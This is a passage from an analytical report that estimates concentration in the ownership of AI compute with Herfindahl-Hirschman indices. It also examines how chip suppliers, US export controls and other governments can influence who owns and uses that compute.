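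The EU has used lower thresholds. According to *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018), a merger there is a cause for concern if it adds more than 250 points in a market that already scores above 1,000. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reports that the EU plans to finalise new merger guidelines by the end of 2026.

A high HHI isn't illegal in itself. Under laws against the abuse of market power, the first consideration is a single company's share. The EU term for such power is a "dominant position", and the Court of Justice held in its 1991 AKZO judgment that a share of 50 per cent is normally enough to show one. For mergers between suppliers and their customers, the US guidelines define monopoly power as a share above 50 per cent, according to the National Law Review.

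### The index for owners

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned about 25, 17, 12.5, 11.5 and 5 per cent of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Their contribution to the HHI is:

625 + 289 + 156.25 + 132.25 + 25 = 1,227.5

CoreWeave's 4.25 per cent adds 18 points and xAI's 2.75 per cent adds 8, for a total of about 1,253.

Chinese companies owned another 5 per cent and unidentified owners the last 17 per cent. Nobody has published a full breakdown of this 22 per cent, but we can set limits on what it adds to the HHI. If it belongs to thousands of tiny owners, it adds almost nothing, and the HHI is 1,253.

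The upper limit comes from dividing it among as few owners as possible, since moving compute from a smaller owner to a larger one always raises the sum of the squares. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, in which case no unlisted owner has more than 4.25 per cent. Five owners of that size would have 21.25 per cent, leaving 0.75 per cent for a sixth:

5 × 4.25² + 0.75² = 91

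The HHI for owners is therefore between about 1,250 and 1,340, the level that seven or eight companies of equal size would produce. The index is probably below the US threshold even if CoreWeave's rank is wrong, since a single owner with the whole 22 per cent would raise it only to 1,253 + 22², or 1,737.

If Microsoft and Amazon, the second- and third-largest owners of AI compute, merged, their combined share would be 29.5 per cent. The HHI would rise by 2 × 17 × 12.5 = 425 points, to between 1,680 and 1,770. If regulators treated the ownership of AI compute as a market, the merger would fall just below both US thresholds but exceed the EU's. The estimates of the two companies' shares aren't accurate enough to be sure that it would stay below the US thresholds.

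### Countries and developers

Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent in China:

72² + 10² = 5,284

No other country is known to have as much as China, so the remaining 18 per cent would add the most points if one country had 10 per cent and another had 8. That would add 164 points, for a total of 5,448.

Most of this index comes from the American share, so errors in the Chinese share make little difference. The cluster list compiled by Pilz and colleagues puts the American share at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent, which gives an index of at least 5,850. Correcting the shares to 65 and 26 per cent, to allow for a possible undercount of Chinese clusters, gives about 4,900. The index can fall below 1,800 only if the American share is below about 42 per cent. The 1,800 threshold has no legal meaning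 for countries, because they don't compete to sell compute as companies do.

Grouping the same chips by the owner's home country gives a higher index. American companies owned 78 to 85 per cent of the total at the end of 2025 and Chinese organisations 9 to 10 per cent, including smuggled chips. These ranges give an HHI of about 6,170 to 7,350, roughly five times the index for individual companies.

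For developers, the result depends on which companies the total includes. Of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to the five leading American developers in December 2025, OpenAI had 28 per cent, Google DeepMind 26, Anthropic 19, Meta Superintelligence Labs 16 and SpaceXAI 10, which gives an HHI of 2,220. This treats the five as the whole market, but Epoch AI's data leave out Chinese developers and the teams at Microsoft and Amazon. Adding one more developer the size of SpaceXAI would lower the index to about 1,920, and adding two would lower it to 1,680.

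The alternative is to measure the five against all the compute in operation, about 16 million H100e. On that basis they contribute only 325 points. If every other developer is smaller than SpaceXAI, the other users can add at most about 240 more.

Epoch AI publishes the underlying estimates but not the HHIs or effective numbers in the table, which were all calculated for this report. The ranges cover only what is unknown about the smaller holders or, for home countries, about the unidentified owners.

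| Holders | Largest share | Concentration ratio | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that own chips, end of 2025 | 25% | 71% (top five) | 1,250–1,340 | 7.4–8.0 |
| Owners' home countries, end of 2025 | 78–85% | 87–95% (top two) | 6,170–7,350 | 1.4–1.6 |
| Host countries, chips acquired since 2022 | 72% | 82% (top two) | 5,280–5,450 | 1.8–1.9 |
| Five frontier developers, compared only with one another, December 2025 | 28% | 100% | 2,220 | 4.5 |
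| The same developers, as a share of all running compute | 11% | 38% (top five) | 330–560 | 18–31 |

### How much the inputs matter

The next table recalculates the HHI for owners under different assumptions.

| Assumption | HHI for owners |
|---|---|
| Central estimates | 1,250–1,340 |
| Google's TPUs at the low end of their interval | 1,160–1,260 |
| Google's TPUs at the high end | 1,330–1,420 |
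| Google installs chips in one quarter, everyone else in two | 1,480–1,560 |
| Google installs chips in two quarters, everyone else in one | 1,110–1,220 |
| All Chinese companies count as one owner, with 5% | 1,280–1,350 |
| The same, with smuggled chips (9.3%) | 1,340–1,390 |
| One company owns everything in the unidentified group | 1,540–1,570 |

Google's share affects the index most because it is the largest. One extra percentage point for Google, taken proportionally from everyone else, adds about 34 points to the index. Google's share ranges from about 22 to 27 per cent across Epoch AI's confidence interval for Google's TPUs, after adjusting the world total to match. To push the index above 1,800, Google would need a share of about 36 or 37 per cent, which means owning at least 8.3 million H100e instead of 5 million if everyone else's holdings stayed the same.

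Counting operational compute instead of sold compute matters only if companies install their chips at different speeds. Google's share would be 31 per cent if it took one quarter to install its chips and the others took two. If Google took two quarters and the others took one, it would have 3 million of 15 million H100e, or 20 per cent.

Mixing purchased and running totals causes a larger error. Dividing each company's purchases by the 12 million H100e estimated to be running, assuming a two-quarter delay, would multiply every share by 1.67 and the HHI by 1.67², or 2.8. The HHI would then appear to be about 3,480, well into the "highly concentrated" range.

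Whether China should count as one owner depends on the question. Epoch AI puts Chinese buyers in one category, without implying that the government owns their chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with one another, so a study of competition should count them separately. A study of what Beijing could do in a conflict might reasonably combine them, but it should then combine the American companies too, as the home-country row of the first table does.

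The unit of measurement also affects the index. For chips sold in the third quarter of 2024, the HHI among chip designers was about 3,710 by number of chips, 4,380 by rated speed and 6,510 by money spent, mainly because Nvidia's share varies widely between units.

### Published indices

Few researchers have published an HHI for AI compute. Akimitsu calculates one for each layer of the AI supply chain, from the models down to the minerals in the chips. For the cloud layer he reports 1,410, close to the range for owners. He calls this figure a "proxy" because it is based on cloud companies' revenue rather than their computing capacity. A lot of that revenue comes from ordinary computing, and it doesn't reflect the chips Meta keeps for its own use.

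The companies may also rank differently by cloud revenue than by AI compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud companies, have 63 per cent of cloud revenue and about 55 per cent of AI compute, and Google has the largest share of the compute. The two indices are therefore similar partly by coincidence.

Akimitsu treats unidentified companies as the lower limit for owners above does, including them in the total but not squaring their combined share, so each index is a minimum. For example, TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, which gives 90², or 8,100. The high-bandwidth memory market scores 4,174. On these figures, concentration is much higher among suppliers of chip components than among cloud companies.

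He also reports an index of about 490 for the developers of frontier models in 2025, based on the number of models released rather than compute. A small developer with several models can therefore have a larger share than a large developer with one. Of the 164 models in the sample, 79 came from China and 68 from the United States. Squaring these two countries' percentage shares and adding the results gives a country index of at least 4,040. Counting models is a poor way to estimate concentration in compute, because the two countries released similar numbers of models but the United States hosts about seven times as much compute as China.

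In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a network of about 9,700 organisations linked by supply contracts, investments, partnerships and other ties. Starting with 36 model developers, they searched news articles, press releases and company blogs published since November 2022, and used a language model to extract the relationships described in more than 13,000 documents.

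Cen and colleagues calculate an HHI of 0.054 for compute and hardware, or 540 on the 10,000-point scale. This measures how widely the documented ties are spread among companies. A contract for a few servers and one for a gigawatt are both ties, so the score can be low even if a few companies own most of the chips. The dataset also leaves out private deals and is most complete around the large model developers.

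### Whether a merger index suits compute

The HHI was designed for companies that sell competing products, and owning an AI chip doesn't necessarily mean selling anything. *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* (2023), a paper about a cryptocurrency network, argues that the index is better suited to services supplied by a few companies than to the ownership or control of an asset. AI compute is both a service and an asset, since Microsoft uses its chips to supply a service to customers, while Google uses many of its chips to run its own search engine and advertising.

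A rough index for the rental market alone would exclude Meta, xAI, Chinese companies and the half of Google's compute that doesn't serve its cloud business, leaving about 13.7 million H100e. If Microsoft, Amazon and the remaining owners rent out all their compute, Microsoft leads with 25 per cent, Amazon and Google have 18 per cent each, and the HHI is between 1,380 and 1,540. That is a little higher than the HHI for all owners, among whom a different company leads. The real figures could be quite different, because Microsoft and Amazon also use some of their chips themselves.

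Even this market may be defined too broadly. A start-up that needs eight chips for a week can choose from dozens of neoclouds, but a frontier developer that needs 100,000 chips on one network has few possible suppliers, most of which may have no free capacity. The market for such large clusters is far more concentrated than the market for small rentals, but nobody has published the shares needed to calculate its index.

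Economists have raised similar objections to the HHI in general, and Akimitsu summarises several. Shapiro (2019) argues that concentration by itself isn't a reliable measure of market power, partly because a company can gain share by being more efficient. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2021) found that US product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally. Akimitsu replies that an index is informative if it covers a product that buyers can't easily replace. That defends his figure for packaging well, but it is less convincing for cloud computing, where the difficulty of switching depends so much on the size of the job.

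The HHI also assumes that the holders act independently. If the five hyperscalers coordinated perfectly, they would contribute 71² = 5,041 points instead of 1,228. Companies can also coordinate partially without merging. Google rents chips to Anthropic and from SpaceX, although all three build competing models. Cen and colleagues warn that closed loops of investment, in which each company funds the next, can be a sign of anti-competitive behaviour. Such ties don't prove coordination, since a company may rent from a rival only because nobody else has chips available, but they make it risky to treat seven or eight effective owners as that many independent decision-makers.

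Competition authorities have looked at these relationships as well as market shares. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds high concentration and barriers to entry at each level of AI infrastructure, alongside rapid innovation. Examples in its *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) include the DRAM cartel, in which memory makers fixed prices, and the Intel rebates case, which concerned discounts for computer makers that bought most or all of their processors from Intel. Akimitsu notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has studied how partnerships between cloud companies and model developers affect access to compute. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in its 2023 review of AI models, considered compute only as a barrier to entering that market.

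As the discounts in the Intel case show, a company can try to exclude its rivals without owning everything they need. The share it needs depends on how much spare capacity the other owners have. Suppose 10 per cent of the world's AI compute is idle. If an owner with 25 per cent withdraws its chips, the others can replace at most 10 percentage points of the loss, and users must do without the remaining 15. Regulators of electricity markets call such a supplier "pivotal". Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would each be pivotal with 10 per cent of compute idle, but none of them would be with 30 per cent idle, even though the HHI would be the same in both cases. The rise in rental prices in early 2026 suggests that spare capacity was scarce.

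The index also doesn't measure how much harm a price rise would do. Under Akimitsu's rule for small changes, a buyer's costs rise by the percentage increase in an input's price multiplied by that input's share of total costs. If compute makes up 60 per cent of a developer's costs, a 10 per cent rise in compute rents raises total costs by about 6 per cent. Gallium, a metal used in chips, has an HHI of 9,804 because China produces nearly all of it, but it makes up so little of a chip's cost that doubling its price would hardly matter. A complete cut-off would still do great harm, because manufacturers can't make the chip without the metal.

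## Chip designers, chip factories and governments with power over other owners

Microsoft owned about 17 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and nearly all of Microsoft's share came from Nvidia. Nvidia buys its processors from TSMC, which makes them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Any of these suppliers could limit how much compute Microsoft adds. The US government could too, because it decides who may receive advanced chips in much of the world. The HHI for owners doesn't measure this power, because neither the suppliers nor the government owns a large share of the chips.

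### Shares at each stage of supply

Nvidia leads chip design but has several competitors. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, compared with 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. Further up the supply chain, some stages have only one important supplier.

| Stage | Largest supplier | Its share | Close to a monopoly? |
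|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design, by H100e sold | Nvidia | 65.5% | No |
| Processors for the four leading US designers | TSMC | Nearly all | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 90% | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | 45–57% | No, but only three companies make nearly all of it |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Yes |

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. The range for memory comes from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 4,174 that Akimitsu reports. If three companies supply the whole market, an HHI of 4,174 means the largest has between 45 per cent (if the second is the same size) and 57 per cent (if the other two are equal).

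Nvidia's share of design is probably falling. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* covers Broadcom's fiscal quarter that ended in the summer of 2026. If the world's stock was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, designers sold about 7 million H100e that quarter, and Google's designs made up roughly 28 per cent of the total, up from 22 per cent in late 2025. The investment research site I/O Fund cites industry researchers who expect Nvidia's share to drop from about 90 to 70 per cent by the end of 2026. Their figures are higher, probably because they count money instead of computing power.

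The companies closest to a monopoly don't receive most of the money. The four US designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone was about $200 billion. By the end of the year, about two thirds of the component spending went to memory, which has three suppliers, rather than to the work that TSMC does almost alone.

### Power over new chips and over installed ones

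A supplier that refuses to sell to a company can't take back the chips the company already has. The company can keep using them, but its share of the world total falls as everybody else buys more. Suppose the supplier provides a fraction *n* of the company's compute, the company would otherwise have kept its share, and no other supplier fills the gap. If the world's stock grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

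remaining share = starting share × (1 − n + n ÷ g^*t*)

The table uses the shares for the end of 2025 and growth of 2.6 times a year.

| Refusal | Part of the customer's compute affected | Starting share | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia refuses Microsoft | Nearly all | 17% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Nvidia refuses Amazon | About 55% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| Nvidia refuses Google | About 20% | 25% | 22% | 21% |
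| TSMC refuses to make any chips for Google | All | 25% | 9.6% | 3.7% |

A company that loses all its new supply therefore loses half its share in just under nine months. Its share falls faster when chip sales are growing faster. If sales had stayed at the 2025 level of 13 million H100e a year, Microsoft would still have had about 10 per cent after a year without new chips.

A customer that Nvidia refused to supply would try to rent compute or buy chips from someone else. Microsoft could turn to AMD or design more of its own chips, but it would have to compete with Nvidia for the same packaging and memory.

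If TSMC instead stopped making AI chips for everyone, no American company would lose share to another, because none of them could grow.

Refusals higher up the supply chain also take longer to affect the owners. A chip designer needs memory only about two months before it sells the finished chip, so a memory maker's refusal would have an effect within a quarter or so. A refusal by ASML would take much longer, because TSMC would keep the machines it has. The four US designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so TSMC could make several times as many AI processors by turning away phone and PC companies, provided there was enough memory and packaging. But Epoch AI expects leading-edge wafers to become a more serious bottleneck as new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which would leave TSMC less room to do this.

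Suppliers have some control over equipment after it is installed. Nvidia provides software updates and replacement parts, and losing them would gradually make a cluster less reliable. Nvidia denies that its chips have a kill switch. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines. That would stop production at a chip factory but wouldn't affect chips already in data centres.

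### What limits each supplier

Nvidia depends on the hyperscalers for about half of its data-centre revenue, and most of them design their own chips. If Nvidia overcharged one of them or held back its orders, that company would have a reason to switch to its own chips faster.

Nvidia has responded by helping smaller buyers grow. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia sells chips to other companies and then rents the computing back for its own cloud division. In September 2025 Nvidia also agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, in a $6.3 billion deal. This makes it easier for a neocloud to borrow money for Nvidia chips. Nvidia's management told investors in 2026 that sales to buyers outside the largest clouds were doubling every year. Such support spreads ownership among more companies but makes those companies depend on Nvidia.

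Google's TPUs are the main alternative to Nvidia's chips. *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, Oracle will offer them to its cloud customers, and about $400 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments involve them. OpenAI and Anthropic can use these deals to bargain with Nvidia. But Google, unlike Nvidia, competes with them for chatbot customers, which makes it a riskier supplier in that respect.

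*Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reports an analyst's forecast of chip numbers. Even if the forecast is right, Nvidia could still sell more computing power than Google builds, because Google's chips have been slower on average.

Neither TPUs nor Trainium chips reduce the industry's dependence on TSMC. Google buys most of its TPUs through Broadcom, which places the orders with TSMC. Intel and Samsung also make advanced processors, and Shilov suggests that Google might need Intel's factories to reach the forecast volume. But moving an existing design to another company's factory usually means redesigning much of the chip, so these alternatives give Google little protection if TSMC suddenly refuses its orders. TSMC has less reason than Google or Nvidia to favour one customer, because it doesn't sell its own chips, rent out compute or build AI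 models.

The three memory makers compete with one another, but while all three are sold out, a customer refused by one would struggle to buy from the others. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including ASML's machines. That suggests the memory makers have the stronger bargaining position for now. ASML has only a handful of customers for its EUV machines, and losing TSMC would be disastrous for it.

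### American export licences

A US export licence is permission from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send a controlled item to a particular buyer. Most AI chips come from Taiwan and many never enter the United States, but American law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which requires a US licence for a product made abroad if certain American technology, software or equipment was used to make it. This applies to almost every advanced chip, so the US government can stop TSMC from sending a chip to Malaysia even if no American company is the buyer or seller.

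The bureau can also control access to the factories. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Huawei had earlier obtained processors from TSMC through an intermediary, and the presumption makes that harder to repeat. In November 2026 the bureau reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based.

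Licensing policy can change without a new law, as when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for H200 sales to China. The policy forbids sales that reduce the supply available to American customers, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests using component data to test whether they do. The roughly 96,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold to China contain about $200 million of memory at $15 a gigabyte, or 2 per cent of the world's supply in the third quarter of 2025. Even this small share leaves less for other buyers when memory is sold out.

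### The November 2026 rule on Chinese access

Until late 2026, US export controls mostly allowed Chinese companies to rent chips that they couldn't buy. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

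Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. An owner or operator that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence.

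Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation:

H100: 1,980 × 8 = 15,840

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 760 H100s

Just over four racks of GB200s would reach the threshold, and Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s in Japan is about 46 times the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one site, so operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster into small linked pieces. Chinese companies would need about 1,360 unlinked sites to rent, without a licence, the 1.03 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates they use abroad. If they lost all of that capacity, the compute available to them at the end of 2025 would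 fall from about 14 to 9 per cent of the world total.

The actual effect will probably be smaller. The bureau may grant licences, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for TikTok users. The same chips can run recommender systems and train language models, so an inspector would need to know what software a tenant was running. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether the government has the capacity to enforce the rule.

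Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk "future export restrictions". Washington is using its power over new supply to influence how chips already installed abroad are used. The threat works well on an operator that wants to expand, but one that already has all the chips it needs could ignore it for a while. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments could be challenged.

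The rule also requires companies to get a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient's ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter meets the reporting requirements, but a Malaysian cloud company needs one. The rule restores licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia, so HUMAIN can't install its announced 600,000 chips without the US government's approval. Both provisions are likely to increase American companies' share of the compute outside the United States.

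Other governments can retaliate. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in general terms. China could, for instance, restrict exports of gallium, since it supplies nearly all of it.

### Powers over chips inside the United States

Export controls have little effect on an American company that buys chips and runs them in the United States. The US government would have to use other laws to take control of that compute.

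The Defense Production Act of 1950 has allowed US presidents to make companies fill defence orders before those of other customers. An order for computing time could qualify, since the act covers services as well as goods. The government would still have to pay, and the companies would keep running the machines. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to force an American cloud company to drop a foreign customer, but it is much less suitable for seizing Google's own TPUs.

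In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress hadn't authorised it. Even when Congress authorises a seizure, the Constitution requires the government to compensate the owners. The United States had about 22 million H100e in mid-2026. Seizing all of it would require about $400 billion in compensation at $18,000 per H100e, the approximate price in a GB200 rack, although cheaper TPUs and older chips would reduce the total.

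### Whether jurisdiction amounts to control

American companies owned 78 to 85 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the United States hosted about 69 per cent. These two shares largely overlap, so the United States had jurisdiction over 78 to 90 per cent, through either the owner or the location. The US government also has power over future supply, because American companies designed 97 per cent of the compute sold in the last quarter of 2025.

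The case for calling this control is that companies usually obey. Nvidia, for example, stopped selling H20s to China when the US government began requiring a licence, even though it had to write off unsold stock. Cloud companies have valuable government contracts and need permits and power connections for new sites, so officials can pressure them without going to court. If existing laws were too weak in a crisis, Congress could pass stronger ones, and the companies couldn't move several gigawatts of data centres abroad in time to escape them.

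The argument against counting these chips as the US government's is that it doesn't decide what they do. Google, Microsoft and their customers decide that for commercial reasons, and officials usually don't know what is running. The government can forbid a sale with a letter, but like any host country, it would need engineers to use a cluster for its own purposes. The courts could also delay or block an order, as they did with President Truman's 1952 order to seize the steel mills.

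The US government has even less control abroad. An American company with a data centre in Malaysia must also follow Malaysian law, and smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China despite export controls. Even when the US licenses a sale to China, the Chinese government can hold up the purchase, as it did with the H200.

American policy has also changed too often to resemble an owner's plan. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't formally cancel it until November 2026. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies outside China during the resulting confusion. The bureau issued the November 2026 rule,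 but its press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

In peacetime, the United States can keep most foreign companies from becoming large owners of advanced chips, but it has no general authority to tell American owners how to use theirs. In a war, Congress would probably give it much more authority, and a large part of the 78 to 90 per cent could then come under real government control. How much would depend on the courts, the companies' cooperation and how quickly officials could find people to run the machines.

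### Taiwan and the Netherlands

Taiwan has a great deal of power over new AI chips, because TSMC packages nearly all the advanced ones there, but very little over chips already installed. The government runs its own export controls, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the list of companies that Taiwanese firms can't supply without a licence. It also limits how soon TSMC can use its newest processes in factories abroad, which helps to keep other countries interested in the island's safety.

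A complete halt in Taiwanese exports, most likely because of a war or blockade, would stop most new supply outside China. Chinese designers would still add perhaps 1.1 million H100e a year from Chinese factories, if they could get enough memory. If China had 8.5 per cent of the world's compute when the halt began and almost nobody else added any, it would have about 12 per cent a year later. American owners would keep most of their lead for several years but would lose their main way to extend it.

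Taiwan is unlikely to stop exports by choice. It relies on the United States for weapons, and chips are its most important export.

The Netherlands has never licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 it has also required licences for many of the company's less advanced machines. American pressure contributed to both decisions. The United States can apply this pressure partly because ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended US controls on foreign-made chip equipment but exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls.

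The Dutch government has emergency powers too. In September 2025 it used a 1952 law to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, and European carmakers began to run short of parts. The Dutch government suspended the order within two months.
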